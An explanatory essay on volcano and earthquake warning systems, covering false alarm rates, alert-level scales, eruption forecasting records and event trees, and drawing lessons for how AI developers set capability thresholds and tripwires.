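# What volcano and earthquake warnings show about setting AI capability thresholds

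## Warnings, thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

A warning threshold is the level a reading must reach before someone issues a warning or starts protecting people. Volcanologists and seismologists have worked with such thresholds for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, now face a similar choice. They have to decide how capable an AI model may become before stronger safeguards, restrictions or a halt are due. With a low threshold, people take precautions they turn out not to need, but with a high one, the danger may arrive before the warning.

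The threshold is only one part of a warning scheme. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps in a volcano early warning system. Scientists collect and interpret monitoring data, judge the level of threat and decide, while still uncertain, whether to alert anyone. Then someone has to pass the warning on, and the people who receive it have to be able to act. A scheme can fail at any of these steps. In 1985 mudflows from the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed more than 23,000 people. The science was adequate and an alert went out in time, but local authorities and residents did not act on it. *Volcano Crisis Communication* (Fearnley, Winson and colleagues, 2017) attributes this partly to technical terms that people in the town of Armero had not understood.

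An AI capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator says further safeguards or restrictions are needed. For instance, a developer might state that it will not release a model able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon unless certain protections are in place. The developer checks whether a model has reached that level by running capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. The steps are much the same as at a volcano. Testers observe and interpret, someone decides, and others have to hear of the decision and carry it out. A tripwire is a threshold combined with a test and a planned response, so that someone must act if the test gives a particular result. The critical level is the level at which serious harm becomes possible. The alert threshold is the reading that sets off the warning, and it can be set below the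 critical level to gain time.

### The four outcomes

Take the simplest kind of warning, a yes or a no about an event that either comes or does not. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Missed warning | Correct silence |

EUMeTrain's training material *What is a contingency table?* calls the last of these a "correct non-event", and the Japan Meteorological Agency calls it a "correct rejection" in its scoring rules.

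The table gives three measures. The hit rate is hits divided by all events (hits plus missed warnings), and is also commonly called the probability of detection, as in Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*. The false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all non-events, as in EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*. The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all warnings. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning needs the ratio, while test designers usually quote the rate. Specialists have trouble with the distinction too, and the journal *Weather and Forecasting* published a correction titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009).

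The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio can differ widely. In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley published tornado forecasts with 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His false alarm rate was under 3%, but his false alarm ratio was 72%. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but a critic pointed out at the time that never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, uses the case to show why plain accuracy is a poor score for forecasts of rare events.

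Filling in the table takes some judgement, for example about how to count late warnings. Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service counted a tornado as a hit even if the warning went out after the tornado had touched down. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, point out that under this rule a service could score 100% without ever warning anyone in advance. In 2016, forecasters gave advance warning of 50% of tornadoes, and including warnings issued mid-tornado raises the figure to 64%.

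Another difficulty is that a warning can't be judged a false alarm without deciding when it expired. Rabaul, a volcano in Papua New Guinea, showed strong unrest (activity above its normal background) from 1983 to 1985, at an economic cost of more than $22 million, and erupted about ten years later. Whether a warning from 1984 counts as a false alarm depends on how long it was meant to last.

Correct decisions not to warn are the hardest outcomes to count, because hardly anyone records them. Brooks and Correia had no count of the times forecasters considered a warning and rightly decided against it, so they assumed that one in ten of the situations under consideration produced a tornado. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, could not count the episodes of unrest that died away without anyone raising the alert.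 Of the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate, only the false alarm rate depends on this missing number, so it is often the least reliable of the three.

### Why most alarms can be false even when the test is good

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 episodes of volcanic unrest end in eruption. If a test correctly flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, it raises 90 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so two in three alarms are false.

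False alarms outnumber hits because there are nine times as many harmless episodes as dangerous ones, not because the test is faulty. Before the test, the odds of eruption are 1 to 9. A flag is 4.5 times as likely in an episode that will end in eruption as in one that will not (90% divided by 20%), so it raises the odds to 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2. That is a one-in-three chance, more than three times the starting figure, so a flag is still useful. The absence of a flag is informative too, since only 10 of the 730 unflagged episodes (1.4%) end in eruption.

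*Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) covers 198 volcanoes that satellites had observed for 18 years. Of these, 25 deformed and erupted, 29 deformed without erupting, 9 erupted without deforming, and 135 did neither. If deformation is the warning sign, the hit rate is 74%, the false alarm rate 18% and the false alarm ratio 54%. These figures overstate how well deformation forecasts eruptions, since some of the 25 deformed only during or after the eruption. When Biggs and colleagues counted only deformation that came before any eruption, the share of deforming volcanoes that erupted fell from 46% to 31%.

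The false alarm ratio also depends on the base rate, the share of episodes that end badly whatever the test finds. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) reviewed reports of unrest between 2000 and mid-2011 and found that about half of the unrest at large calderas and at stratovolcanoes (steep, cone-shaped volcanoes) led to eruption. In 1,000 episodes with that base rate, the same imaginary test would give 450 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The higher base rate alone cuts the false alarm ratio from 67% to 18%.

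The true base rate is probably lower than half, though, because observers are less likely to report unrest that comes to nothing. So a false alarm ratio from one setting is little use in another unless you know how common the danger is in both. There is no record from which to work out a base rate for an AI ability that no model has yet shown.

### Moving the threshold

Forecasters could respond to 180 false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they warn. Signal detection theory, which Brooks and Correia apply to tornadoes, gives a way to work out how many more dangerous cases they would then miss. It assumes that a forecaster can put all the evidence on a single scale and warns only above a certain score. Dangerous cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so raising that score removes hits as well as false alarms.

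How much the groups overlap doesn't depend on where the threshold sits. A standard measure of the overlap is D′, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the test in the example has a D′ of about 2.1. The other rows below use the same assumption, again for 1,000 episodes of which 100 end in eruption.

| Evidence and threshold | Hits | Missed warnings | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
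|---|---|---|---|---|
| D′ 2.1, lower threshold | 95 | 5 | 285 | 75% |
| D′ 2.1, original threshold | 90 | 10 | 180 | 67% |
| D′ 2.1, higher threshold | 80 | 20 | 90 | 53% |
| D′ 3.0, threshold chosen to catch 95 | 95 | 5 | 79 | 45% |

Raising the threshold from the original level to the higher one halves the false alarms but doubles the missed eruptions. No threshold setting reduces both kinds of error. Both fall only in the last row, which requires better evidence, either from new instruments or from a better understanding of what the readings mean.

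American tornado warnings show both kinds of change. Forecasters gave advance warning of about a quarter of tornadoes in 1986 and about two-thirds by the early 2000s. Some of that gain came from better evidence. D′ began to rise in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar network. Forecasters also lowered their threshold in the late 1990s, which added to the gain.

Then in 2012 the figures moved the other way. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16, while the false alarm ratio also fell and D′ stayed roughly the same. Brooks and Correia infer from this pattern that forecasters raised their threshold in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, but they had no record of such a decision. The Weather Service also shortened its default warning from 45 to 30 minutes at about that time, which accounts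 for some of the drop. Still, their explanation fits the fact that warnings for severe thunderstorms, where forecasters faced no such pressure, hardly changed in 2012.

They estimated that each percentage-point reduction in the false alarm ratio lowered the detection rate by about two points. A government inspector later faulted the service for missing its detection and lead-time goals since 2011, according to E&E News' *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds*.

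Whether that was a good trade depends on what each error costs, and Brooks and Correia knew of no estimates of those costs for tornadoes. The usual metric is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of a protective measure divided by the loss it would prevent.

### Why volcanoes and earthquakes teach different things

Volcanoes usually show signs of unrest before they erupt, but the signs are ambiguous. Unrest can last from minutes to decades, according to PreventionWeb's *From rest to eruption*. Phillipson and colleagues found that the median length of reported unrest before an eruption was 35 days at stratovolcanoes, about twice that at large calderas, and 137 days at shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping. At complex volcanoes it was two days, though that figure is based on only three cases.

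Scientists can revise their estimate of the chance of an eruption as the warning signs develop. At Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, a joint Philippine and American team put the chance of an eruption at 40% three weeks before one began, then warned that one was likely within two weeks, and finally within 24 hours. Volcano warnings are therefore the ones to study for graded alerts, and for how to act on signs that build up over weeks and may still come to nothing. An AI developer is in a similar position when each new model scores a little higher on a test for a dangerous capability.

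There is no equivalent for earthquakes. A prediction has to give the time, place and magnitude, and no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake in that sense, according to the US Geological Survey's *ShakeAlert* (2018). Scientists can, however, calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area over a number of years.

Two useful kinds of warning remain. One is earthquake early warning, which starts after the ground has begun to move. Instruments near the source detect the first waves, and an automatic alert reaches people further away a few seconds before the strong shaking. That is too little time to deliberate, so engineers have to settle the trigger and the response beforehand, which makes this the closest counterpart to an AI tripwire among natural hazard warnings.

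The second kind is an advisory that the risk is higher than usual for a while. In June 2026 Japan's meteorological agency warned at an emergency press conference that strong tremors were possible within a week, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Жителей Японии предупредили о сильных землетрясениях в течение недели*, 2026). Suppose an advisory marks a rise in the chance of an earthquake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Then 99 advisories in 100 will pass without an earthquake, even if every one of them is correct. At those odds it is sensible for people to check their supplies, but evacuating a city would be hard to justify.

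### A bad outcome is not always a bad decision

In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for four months as the volcano La Soufrière became more active. There was a series of steam-driven explosions, then the volcano quietened, and nobody died. The crisis cost about $300 million at the time, or more than $1 billion in today's money. The evacuation and the economic rescue that followed accounted for 90% of that, and the authorities would have spent almost nothing if they had known how the eruption would turn out.

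The evacuation was a false alarm in the table of outcomes, but it was defensible given what people knew at the time. Phillipson and colleagues cite a later analysis which concluded that, in a major eruption, the evacuation would have saved the lives of a substantial proportion of the evacuees. An official who evacuates whenever the chance of eruption reaches one in three should expect no eruption two times out of three. Someone who ignores a one-in-three chance of mass death and sees no eruption has been lucky, even though the table counts the decision not to warn as correct.

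Winson and colleagues build this distinction into their scoring. A third of the volcano alerts they studied accompanied unrest that died away without an eruption. They count these alerts as appropriate because, according to the reports, the alert level had matched the state of the volcano. This rule is sensible, but it could excuse almost any false alarm if the people who raised the alert also get to explain afterwards why it was reasonable. A false alarm is much harder to excuse this way if they write down their estimate of the probability before anyone knows the outcome. With enough of these estimates, an outsider can check whether events given a one-in-three chance happen about one time in three.

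## What volcano alert levels mean, and how often they were raised in time

Most volcano observatories publish an alert level, usually on a scale of four to six steps, and raise or lower it as the volcano changes. Their record is harder to score than a series of yes-or-no warnings because you first have to know what each level means. Levels with similar numbers and colours can mean very different things in different countries.

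### Where the scales came from

Formal scales date from the 1980s. When Mount St. Helens in Washington State became active in 1980, US government scientists started with a scheme modelled on the National Weather Service's warnings, but it could not keep up with the eruption. They switched to written statements about current conditions and the weeks ahead. Between 1980 and 1986 the observatory there accurately warned of 19 out of 21 explosions, sometimes three weeks in advance. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) traces the push for a formal scale to the confidence this success gave scientists.

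The observatory at Rabaul drew up one of the first alert scales during the unrest of the early 1980s but never formally published it. In 1985 a United Nations report on volcanic emergencies included a model scale that gave, for each stage, the signs to look for, a rough time period and a recommended response for disaster managers. Many later scales dropped one or two of these, and some of the trouble with alert levels comes from people assuming all three are still there.

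Airlines needed a simpler system. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew through ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska, lost power in all four engines and dropped 4 km before the crew restarted them. By February 1990 the Alaska Volcano Observatory was using a four-colour code for aviation. When its chief scientist first presented the idea at a staff meeting, the specialists expanded it into a six-by-six matrix to satisfy everyone, but they went back to four colours after the meeting.

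In 1991, scientists at Pinatubo made a five-level alert scale to simplify their dealings with local officials. According to Winson and colleagues, the Philippine volcano institute then extended it to Mayon, Taal, Kanlaon and Bulusan. In 2006, the US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced the separate schemes of its five observatories with a single national standard.

### Four national scales

The table lists the levels of three national scales from lowest to highest. The US terms have no numbers, so their position in the table shows only their order.

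| Level | United States: ground term / aviation colour | New Zealand | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | No unrest | |
| 1 | Normal / Green | Minor unrest | Potential for increased activity |
| 2 | Advisory / Yellow | Moderate to heightened unrest | Do not approach the crater |
| 3 | Watch / Orange | Minor eruption | Do not approach the volcano |
| 4 | Warning / Red | Moderate eruption | Evacuation of the elderly and others |
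| 5 | | Major eruption | Evacuate |

The American terms are for people on the ground and the colours are for aircraft. They usually change together, but *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) gives exceptions. A lava flow that threatens a town but produces little ash might justify Warning and Orange, while a huge ash cloud that stays clear of inhabited areas might justify Watch and Red. USGS's current page, *Alert Level System*, uses essentially the same definitions.

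A Watch alert means either that unrest is growing and an eruption has become more likely, or that an eruption has begun but poses limited hazards. USGS scientists do not assign Normal to a volcano without instruments on the ground, however quiet it looks, because they can't confirm that there is no unrest. An AI developer could likewise treat a model that nobody has tested for a dangerous ability as unassigned rather than safe.

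New Zealand's alert levels are based on what a volcano is doing. Levels 1 and 2 are for unrest, and levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions already in progress, as the volcano specialist Scott explains on the website of GeoNet, the national monitoring service. GeoNet's official table lists the most likely hazards at each level but gives no advice on what to do.

In Japan, each alert level above 1 is an instruction. According to Takagi, the Japan Meteorological Agency has introduced these levels since 2007 at 49 volcanoes that it monitors continuously, with danger areas and recommended actions for each. Komatsu, who works at the agency, says the number of earthquakes is one criterion for choosing a level, and argues that the scheme lets local governments react quickly even to a sudden eruption. In August 2026 the agency raised Mount Aso from level 2 to level 3 because of stronger tremor and rapidly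 growing gas emissions. The change closed the mountain to visitors, according to Jiji Press' *Volcanic Alert for Mount Aso in Kumamoto Raised to Level 3* (2026).

Five alert levels can still be too few. In *Details of Volcanic Activity (Extra)*, a notice to hikers, the Mt. Yakedake Volcano Disaster Management Council advised people to stay off a Japanese volcano because the risk of an eruption had risen, even though the alert level was still 1.

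The Philippine scale has five levels, with criteria that vary by volcano to allow for physical differences. The same run of earthquakes could therefore justify one level at Mayon and another at Taal. The top level means that an eruption is imminent or under way, as it does on every scale that Winson and colleagues examined.

No international model makes one country's level 2 equal to another's, according to Discover's *How Can You Tell if a Volcano Is Restless?*, so a traveller who knows what level 3 means in Japan would misunderstand it in New Zealand. The Volcanic Unrest Index, which the article also introduces, covers only unrest. The aviation code is the exception, because pilots cross many countries and need the same colours in all of them. Even so, *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation* (Guffanti and Miller, 2013) reports that only the United States, Russia, New Zealand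 and Iceland used it fully that year.

### What a level can be built on

New Zealand revised its scale in 2014, and the preparations produced the clearest account of the choices involved. Potter and colleagues interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the old scale, including emergency managers and people in aviation and insurance. Potter also spent three years observing how volcanologists set the levels. The group found that a scale could be based on observed activity, the underlying process, hazard, risk or a mixture of these. A scale can also be based on required actions, as in Japan, but the group ruled this out for New Zealand, where scientists set the level and emergency managers decide on the response.

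A hypothetical volcano shows how much the choice matters. It has strong earthquakes and rising gas emissions, and magma (molten rock) is close to the surface but has not erupted. Scientists put the chance of an eruption in the next month at one in five. Nobody lives within 20 km, but boats bring visitors to the crater every day.

| Basis of the scale | What someone has to judge | Where this volcano would stand |
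|---|---|---|
| Observed activity | What the volcano is doing now | Below the middle, since there is unrest but no eruption |
| Underlying process | Where the magma is | Near the top, since the magma is shallow |
| Hazard | How likely dangerous material is to reach a given place | High at the crater, low at the nearest town |
| Risk | How likely people are to come to harm | High while the tours run, low once they stop |
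| Required action | What people should do | Close the crater, but evacuate nobody |

Real volcanoes also rank differently on scales of activity and risk. Auckland, a city of 1.4 million, sits on a volcanic field that has never produced a very large eruption, as far as geologists can tell. Potter and colleagues therefore think the field is very unlikely to reach level 5 on a scale of observed activity, although even a modest eruption there could be a disaster. On a risk scale, Auckland could reach the top level, while Macauley Island never could, however violently it erupted, because nobody lives there.

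Authorities also delayed the highest alert level at Sinabung, Indonesia, in 2013. Ash columns were rising 7 to 10 km, but few people on the ground were in danger. The authorities waited until the summit lava dome was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would be proportionate to the risk. Winson and colleagues attribute this account to a personal communication from a volcanologist. They also compared two unnamed countries and found that observatories in both were more likely to raise the level appropriately where more people lived nearby. Officials seem to consider risk even when it isn't part of the alert scale.

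Most AI capability thresholds resemble the top row of the table, because testers judge what a model can do. A risk-based threshold would put the same model on different levels depending on who could use it and what protections were in place.

Potter and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of scale, and nine scientists and eight users replied. The scientists clearly preferred scales based on observed activity, which had an average rank of 1.9, where 1 is best. The users ranked a mixture of activity and hazard highest, at 2.6, but three other kinds came within half a rank of it, so they had no clear preference. Both groups ranked scales based on risk last. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that people found risk too uncertain to assess and had little experience of such scales.

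The scientists had good reason to base the scale on activity, which they can see and describe with less interpretation. A scale based on the underlying process would be more informative, but one scientist pointed out that using it would imply they always knew where the magma was. After the volcano Tongariro erupted in 2012, one user remarked that it might take months to understand the process, and by then the warning would be useless. But some emergency managers had trouble deciding what to do based on a description of activity.

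Even a scale of observed activity leaves room for judgement. When activity was near the boundary between two levels, some scientists hesitated to vote for the higher one because they expected emergency managers to respond excessively. Others voted for a higher level because they wanted emergency managers to respond.

Most participants, scientists and users alike, also wanted the scale to include a forecast. But a forecast needs a time period, and the same wording would have to suit every volcano in the country. Some scientists also feared losing credibility if they forecast an eruption that didn't happen. The 2014 scale was therefore still based on observed activity, with forecasts left to written bulletins. Its designers added a second level for unrest. Under the old scale, Ruapehu and White Island, two frequently active volcanoes, were at level 1 and could not go higher until they erupted.

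### What the United States gained and lost with one standard

A national scale has to suit every volcano in the country and everyone who uses it. USGS wanted its 2006 standard to reduce confusion, and took the terms Watch and Warning from weather forecasts because emergency managers already knew them. USGS also faced pressure because aviation was adopting one colour code internationally and the federal government was reorganising emergency management after the September 2001 attacks.

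Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, studied how all five US volcano observatories used the standardised system. Between 2007 and 2009 she carried out 93 interviews with scientists and users and observed the observatories at work. She found that the observatories did not apply the standard scale uniformly. Their decisions to change a level depended not only on the volcano but also on wider social and environmental risks, which differed from place to place. If so, the standard gave the country common terms but made alert levels less comparable than intended.

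The common scale covers eruptions and the unrest before them, but not the gas and mudflows that can kill people near volcanoes when no eruption is in progress. Several observatories set up separate alerts for these hazards, such as those for gas in Hawaii and mudflows in the Cascade mountains.

Much of the communication took place by telephone. When an observatory changed the level, its staff first rang the main agencies in a fixed order, which gave people a chance to ask why. New Zealand's emergency managers had similarly told Potter and colleagues that in a local crisis they would ring a scientist rather than consult the table.

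Fearnley's interviews show how people used the scale, but not whether warnings became more accurate after 2006. She recommended putting less effort into refining the standard and more into contact between scientists and users. *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)* (2012) likewise argues for a less prescriptive scale with room for local needs. The volcanologist Papale would drop levels and give officials probabilities instead.

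### Whakaari in 2019

The New Zealand volcano Whakaari, also known as White Island, erupted in December 2019, killing people on the island. The alert level was 2, which did not stop the regular tourist trips there. According to The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts*, GeoNet raised the level to 4 after the eruption, lowered it to 3 later that day, and returned it to 2 three days later. On the day it returned to 2, volcanologists said rising tremor had increased the chance of another eruption within 24 hours to 50–60%.

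This was all correct by the scale's own definitions. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions in progress, and there was no eruption that Thursday. Level 2 is therefore normally the highest level a New Zealand volcano can reach before it erupts, whether the chance of an eruption the next day is one in a thousand or one in two. GeoNet states that an eruption can occur at any level, and the level was 1 when Whakaari previously erupted, in 2016.

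But 2 out of 5 sounds reassuring, and research by Potter and colleagues, which ended several years before the disaster, helps explain why. They found that some users judged a level by its position between 0 and 5, as if the steps were equal. They also warned that some users did not read the accompanying bulletin if the number was unchanged, even though a bulletin might forecast an imminent eruption while the level stayed at 1.

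The Business Standard reported that the lowering of the level confused many observers. The case shows that the scale had no step for what the scientists knew that Thursday. An official who wanted to close the island at a 50% chance of eruption would have needed to read the forecast, because the alert level was moving in the opposite direction. How tour operators and visitors had understood level 2 before the eruption is less clear, so the case does not prove that a misreading led to deaths.

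GNS Science (2024), which sets New Zealand's alert levels, still explains that they reflect current activity and are not forecasts. During later eruptive activity at Whakaari, one of GeoNet's *Volcanic Activity Bulletins* left the level at 3 and warned in its text that sudden explosions could threaten life on the crater floor.

An AI developer's announcement that a model is below a capability threshold also describes the present. It covers one model, tested in a particular way on a particular date. Readers could easily mistake it for a forecast about the next model, or about the same model with better tools.

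### How often the level went up in time

Winson and colleagues compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. Italy and Iceland are missing because they either did not publish alert levels or had no records the researchers could obtain. For each eruption, the researchers plotted the alert level from 30 days before the start until the end, and sorted the results into five patterns.

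| What happened to the alert level | Their label | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed where it was throughout | Missed | 75 | 39% |
| It went up only after the eruption had begun | Too late | 76 | 39% |
| It went up, then down again before the eruption | Premature | 5 | 3% |
| It went up beforehand, but not far enough | Almost | 28 | 14% |
| It went up in steps to a suitably high level | Timely | 10 | 5% |

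In 151 of the 194 eruptions, the level gave no advance notice. Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" as appropriate, for a total of 38 eruptions, or 19% by their rounding.

That is a poor record, though it looks worse than it was, partly because most of the eruptions were small. Of the 194, 154 were at 2 or below on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. Some of these were puffs of ash or steam explosions with few or no detectable signs beforehand. Still, the level was raised too late or not at all for about two-thirds of the 34 eruptions at VEI 3. The design of the scale probably matters too. If a country keeps its upper levels for eruptions in progress, as New Zealand does, its observatories will find it hard to issue alerts that count as timely.

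The kind of volcano made a clear difference to how often alert levels were raised in time. An open-vent volcano has an open path for magma to reach the surface, releases gas continuously and tends to have small, frequent eruptions. A closed-vent volcano can lie dormant for decades or centuries, and its magma has to break through rock to reach the surface.

| | Open vent (148 eruptions) | Closed vent (46 eruptions) |
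|---|---|---|
| Timely | 3% | 10% |
| Almost | 12% | 19% |
| Missed | 43% | 22% |
| Alerts with no eruption, as a share of all alerts | 28% | 42% |

Winson and colleagues give a physical explanation for this. Breaking rock produces stronger signals, which give scientists more evidence, but magma often stalls on the way up and no eruption follows. Scientists may also be quicker to raise the level at a volcano that has been silent for a century, which would by itself produce more hits and more false alarms. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, or whether both are.

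Better equipment also seems to help, but only above a certain point. The share of eruptions with an appropriate alert level was 14% at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers and 43% at those with three or four, which also had better ground-movement and gas monitoring. However, the researchers had to use each volcano's latest known equipment, which was not necessarily what it had when it erupted.

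### How 19% becomes 55%

One third of the alerts ended with no eruption in the following 30 days. Winson and colleagues also count these as appropriate, which raises the success rate from 19% to 55%.

The jump from 19% to 55% reflects more than one decision, because the denominator also changes. The 19% is a share of eruptions, while the 55% is a share of alerts and so leaves out the 75 eruptions for which nobody raised the level. The reported percentages imply about 59 alerts without an eruption, which is enough to calculate the alternative figures.

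| What goes into the score | Appropriate | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions only | 38 | 194 | 20% |
| All alerts, with those not followed by eruption as failures | 38 | 178 | 21% |
| All alerts, with those not followed by eruption as successes | 97 | 178 | 55% |
| The same, plus the 75 eruptions with no alert | 97 | 253 | 38% |

When only alerts are counted, reclassifying those 59 cases raises the score from 21% to 55%. As a measure of how well observatories did overall, 38% seems fairer than 55%, because leaving out the 75 failures where no alert was raised makes any observatory that rarely raises its level look better than it is.

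Whether the 59 cases are successes depends on what the alert level was for. If it describes unrest, raising it during unrest is correct whether or not an eruption follows. An alert without an eruption is a false alarm if people take the level as a forecast, and those who evacuated probably won't be satisfied that it accurately described the earthquakes.

The same ambiguity affects the empty box in the table of outcomes. Suppose a volcano becomes slightly restless, nobody raises the level, and the unrest dies away. Leaving the level unchanged was correct if the scale is meant to forecast eruptions, but wrong if it is meant to describe the volcano's current state. Winson and colleagues could not count these episodes, though from experience they thought there might be many. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of all unrest led observatories to raise the level.

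AI developers could avoid this gap with fairly little effort by recording every test result that made someone consider stronger safeguards, even when the developer decided not to add them.

Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alert levels more freely, noting that missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. But they count an alert as premature only if it was lowered shortly before an eruption. Including false alarms adds the 59 alerts with no eruption, which makes the comparison 151 to 64, much less one-sided. Their advice still looks reasonable, at least if a missed eruption does at least as much harm as a false alarm.

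From about 2005, observatories issued at least one alert per eruption on average, which they had not done in the years before. Appropriate alerts became more common, and so did alerts without an eruption. Better instruments or a greater willingness to act under uncertainty could explain this.

### Alaska scores its own warnings

Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, measured how often one observatory warned of eruptions in time, as Winson and colleagues had done worldwide. Most of Cameron's team worked at the observatory, so this is largely a self-assessment, but they published the full list of events, which covers 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes from 1989 to 2017. They counted any formal warning before an eruption as a success, even if the alert level rose by only one step, which is an easier standard than Winson and colleagues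 used.

The observatory forecast 7 of the 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working local network of seismometers, or 33%. At volcanoes without one, it forecast 2 of 32, or 6%. Unlike the global study, this one classified each eruption by the equipment in place at the time, so it is better evidence that monitoring matters.

The average combines two very different records. The observatory forecast all four large eruptions (VEI 3 or more) at monitored volcanoes that had not erupted for over 15 years, with between about 18 hours and 130 days of notice. At monitored volcanoes that erupt more often, it forecast only 3 of 16 eruptions. Okmok, one of these volcanoes, had a dense network of instruments when it had a large eruption in 2008, yet clear seismic signs began less than two hours beforehand. More instruments of the same kind might not have helped much there, though Cameron and colleagues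 think that sensors closer to the vents and other kinds of data could help.

When the observatory does not forecast an eruption, it can still try to detect it quickly. It issued no notice at the time of 10 eruptions, all at volcanoes without a local network, most recently in 2002. For monitored eruptions that it did not forecast, the average delay before a written notice fell from about two days to about six hours in the most recent decade. Faster notices help airlines divert planes, but they do not protect people who are at the crater when an eruption begins.

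Cameron and colleagues also examined how often an alert was associated with an eruption. At monitored volcanoes, the observatory made 31 initial changes from Green to Yellow. An eruption had already begun in 8 cases and followed in 6. In the other 17, there was either no eruption or no certain one.

They count just one false alarm in the record because they apply the term only to Red. It was at Mount Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory twice raised the level to Red and no eruption followed. Yellow means only that activity is above background, and the observatory often uses it without expecting an eruption. An airline that treated Yellow as a forecast and rerouted its flights at each first change to Yellow would have done so needlessly in up to 17 of 23 cases, excluding the 8 eruptions already under way.

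## Turning ambiguous signals into a probability

An alert level describes the state of a volcano, but an official deciding whether to move people also needs to know how likely an eruption is. Volcanologists can estimate that probability even when they are unsure what is causing the unrest. They usually split the question into smaller ones, estimate a probability for each, and multiply the probabilities.

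### Why unrest is hard to read

Rising magma cracks rock, lifts the ground and releases gas, but heated groundwater under pressure can do the same. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) examines each sign in turn. Small earthquakes may come from magma, from water and steam moving through cracks, or from ordinary faults nearby. Sulphur dioxide is a better sign of shallow magma, but groundwater and tropical rain can remove it before anyone measures it, so its absence is only weak evidence against shallow magma. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, a fall in sulphur dioxide could mean either that activity deep down was fading or that gas had become trapped and an explosion was close.

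Even when scientists know that rising magma is causing the unrest, they can't be sure the volcano will erupt, because magma often stalls on the way up. Unrest can also be dangerous when no magma is moving. Sandri, Andrade and Bernard (2017) point out that heated groundwater can cause steam-driven eruptions, such as the one at Ontake in Japan that killed dozens of hikers in September 2014.

A high score on an AI capability evaluation can be similarly ambiguous, because the model may have the ability or may just have seen the answers in training.

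### The event tree, branch by branch

An event tree is a diagram of possible outcomes in which each branch has a probability that assumes the previous step has happened. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, use a seven-step tree for Campi Flegrei, a large caldera next to Naples. The hazard they consider is a pyroclastic flow, a fast current of hot gas and ash that hugs the ground. These are their values for a month that starts quietly:

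| Step | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will unrest occur this month? | 0.008 |
| 2 | If so, is magma the cause? | 0.2 |
| 3 | If so, will the magma reach the surface? | 0.5 |
| 4 | If so, where will it break out? | A map of 1 km squares, drawn from the area's faults and 21 past eruptions |
| 5 | How large will the eruption be? | VEI 2 or less: 0.14; VEI 3: 0.52; VEI 4: 0.28; VEI 5 or more: 0.06 |
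| 6 | Will an eruption of that size produce a pyroclastic flow? | 0.05, 0.35, 0.75 and 0.75 for the same four sizes |
| 7 | Will the flow reach a particular square? | A model of how far flows travel |

Multiplying the first three values gives 0.0008, or a 1 in 1,250 chance of an eruption that month. That is about 1% a year.

For steps 5 and 6, you multiply the probability of each size by the chance that an eruption of that size produces a flow, then add the four results. The total, 0.44, is the chance that an eruption of any size produces a flow. The chance of a flow somewhere in the caldera is therefore about 0.00036 a month, or 1 in 2,800.

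Suppose unrest begins, with nearly all the abnormal readings coming from beneath Monte Nuovo, one of the caldera's past vents. Step 1 is now certain, so its value becomes 1. With no other change, the chance of an eruption rises to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, 125 times the quiet-period figure. Marzocchi and Woo set the chance at 0.2 in their imaginary crisis, so the details of the readings only double it, a much smaller factor than the onset of unrest contributes.

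The readings also change step 4, shifting the likely vent towards Monte Nuovo. Step 5 stays the same because monitoring gives no useful information about how large the eruption will be. The next table shows the effect on a single square near Monte Nuovo. I had to invent two numbers for the last row, assuming that 2% of flows would reach the square before the shift in location and 20% after it.

| Monthly chance of | Quiet period | Unrest near Monte Nuovo |
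|---|---|---|
| An eruption | 0.0008 | 0.2 |
| A pyroclastic flow somewhere | 0.00036 | 0.09 |
| A flow reaching the square | 0.000007 | 0.018 |

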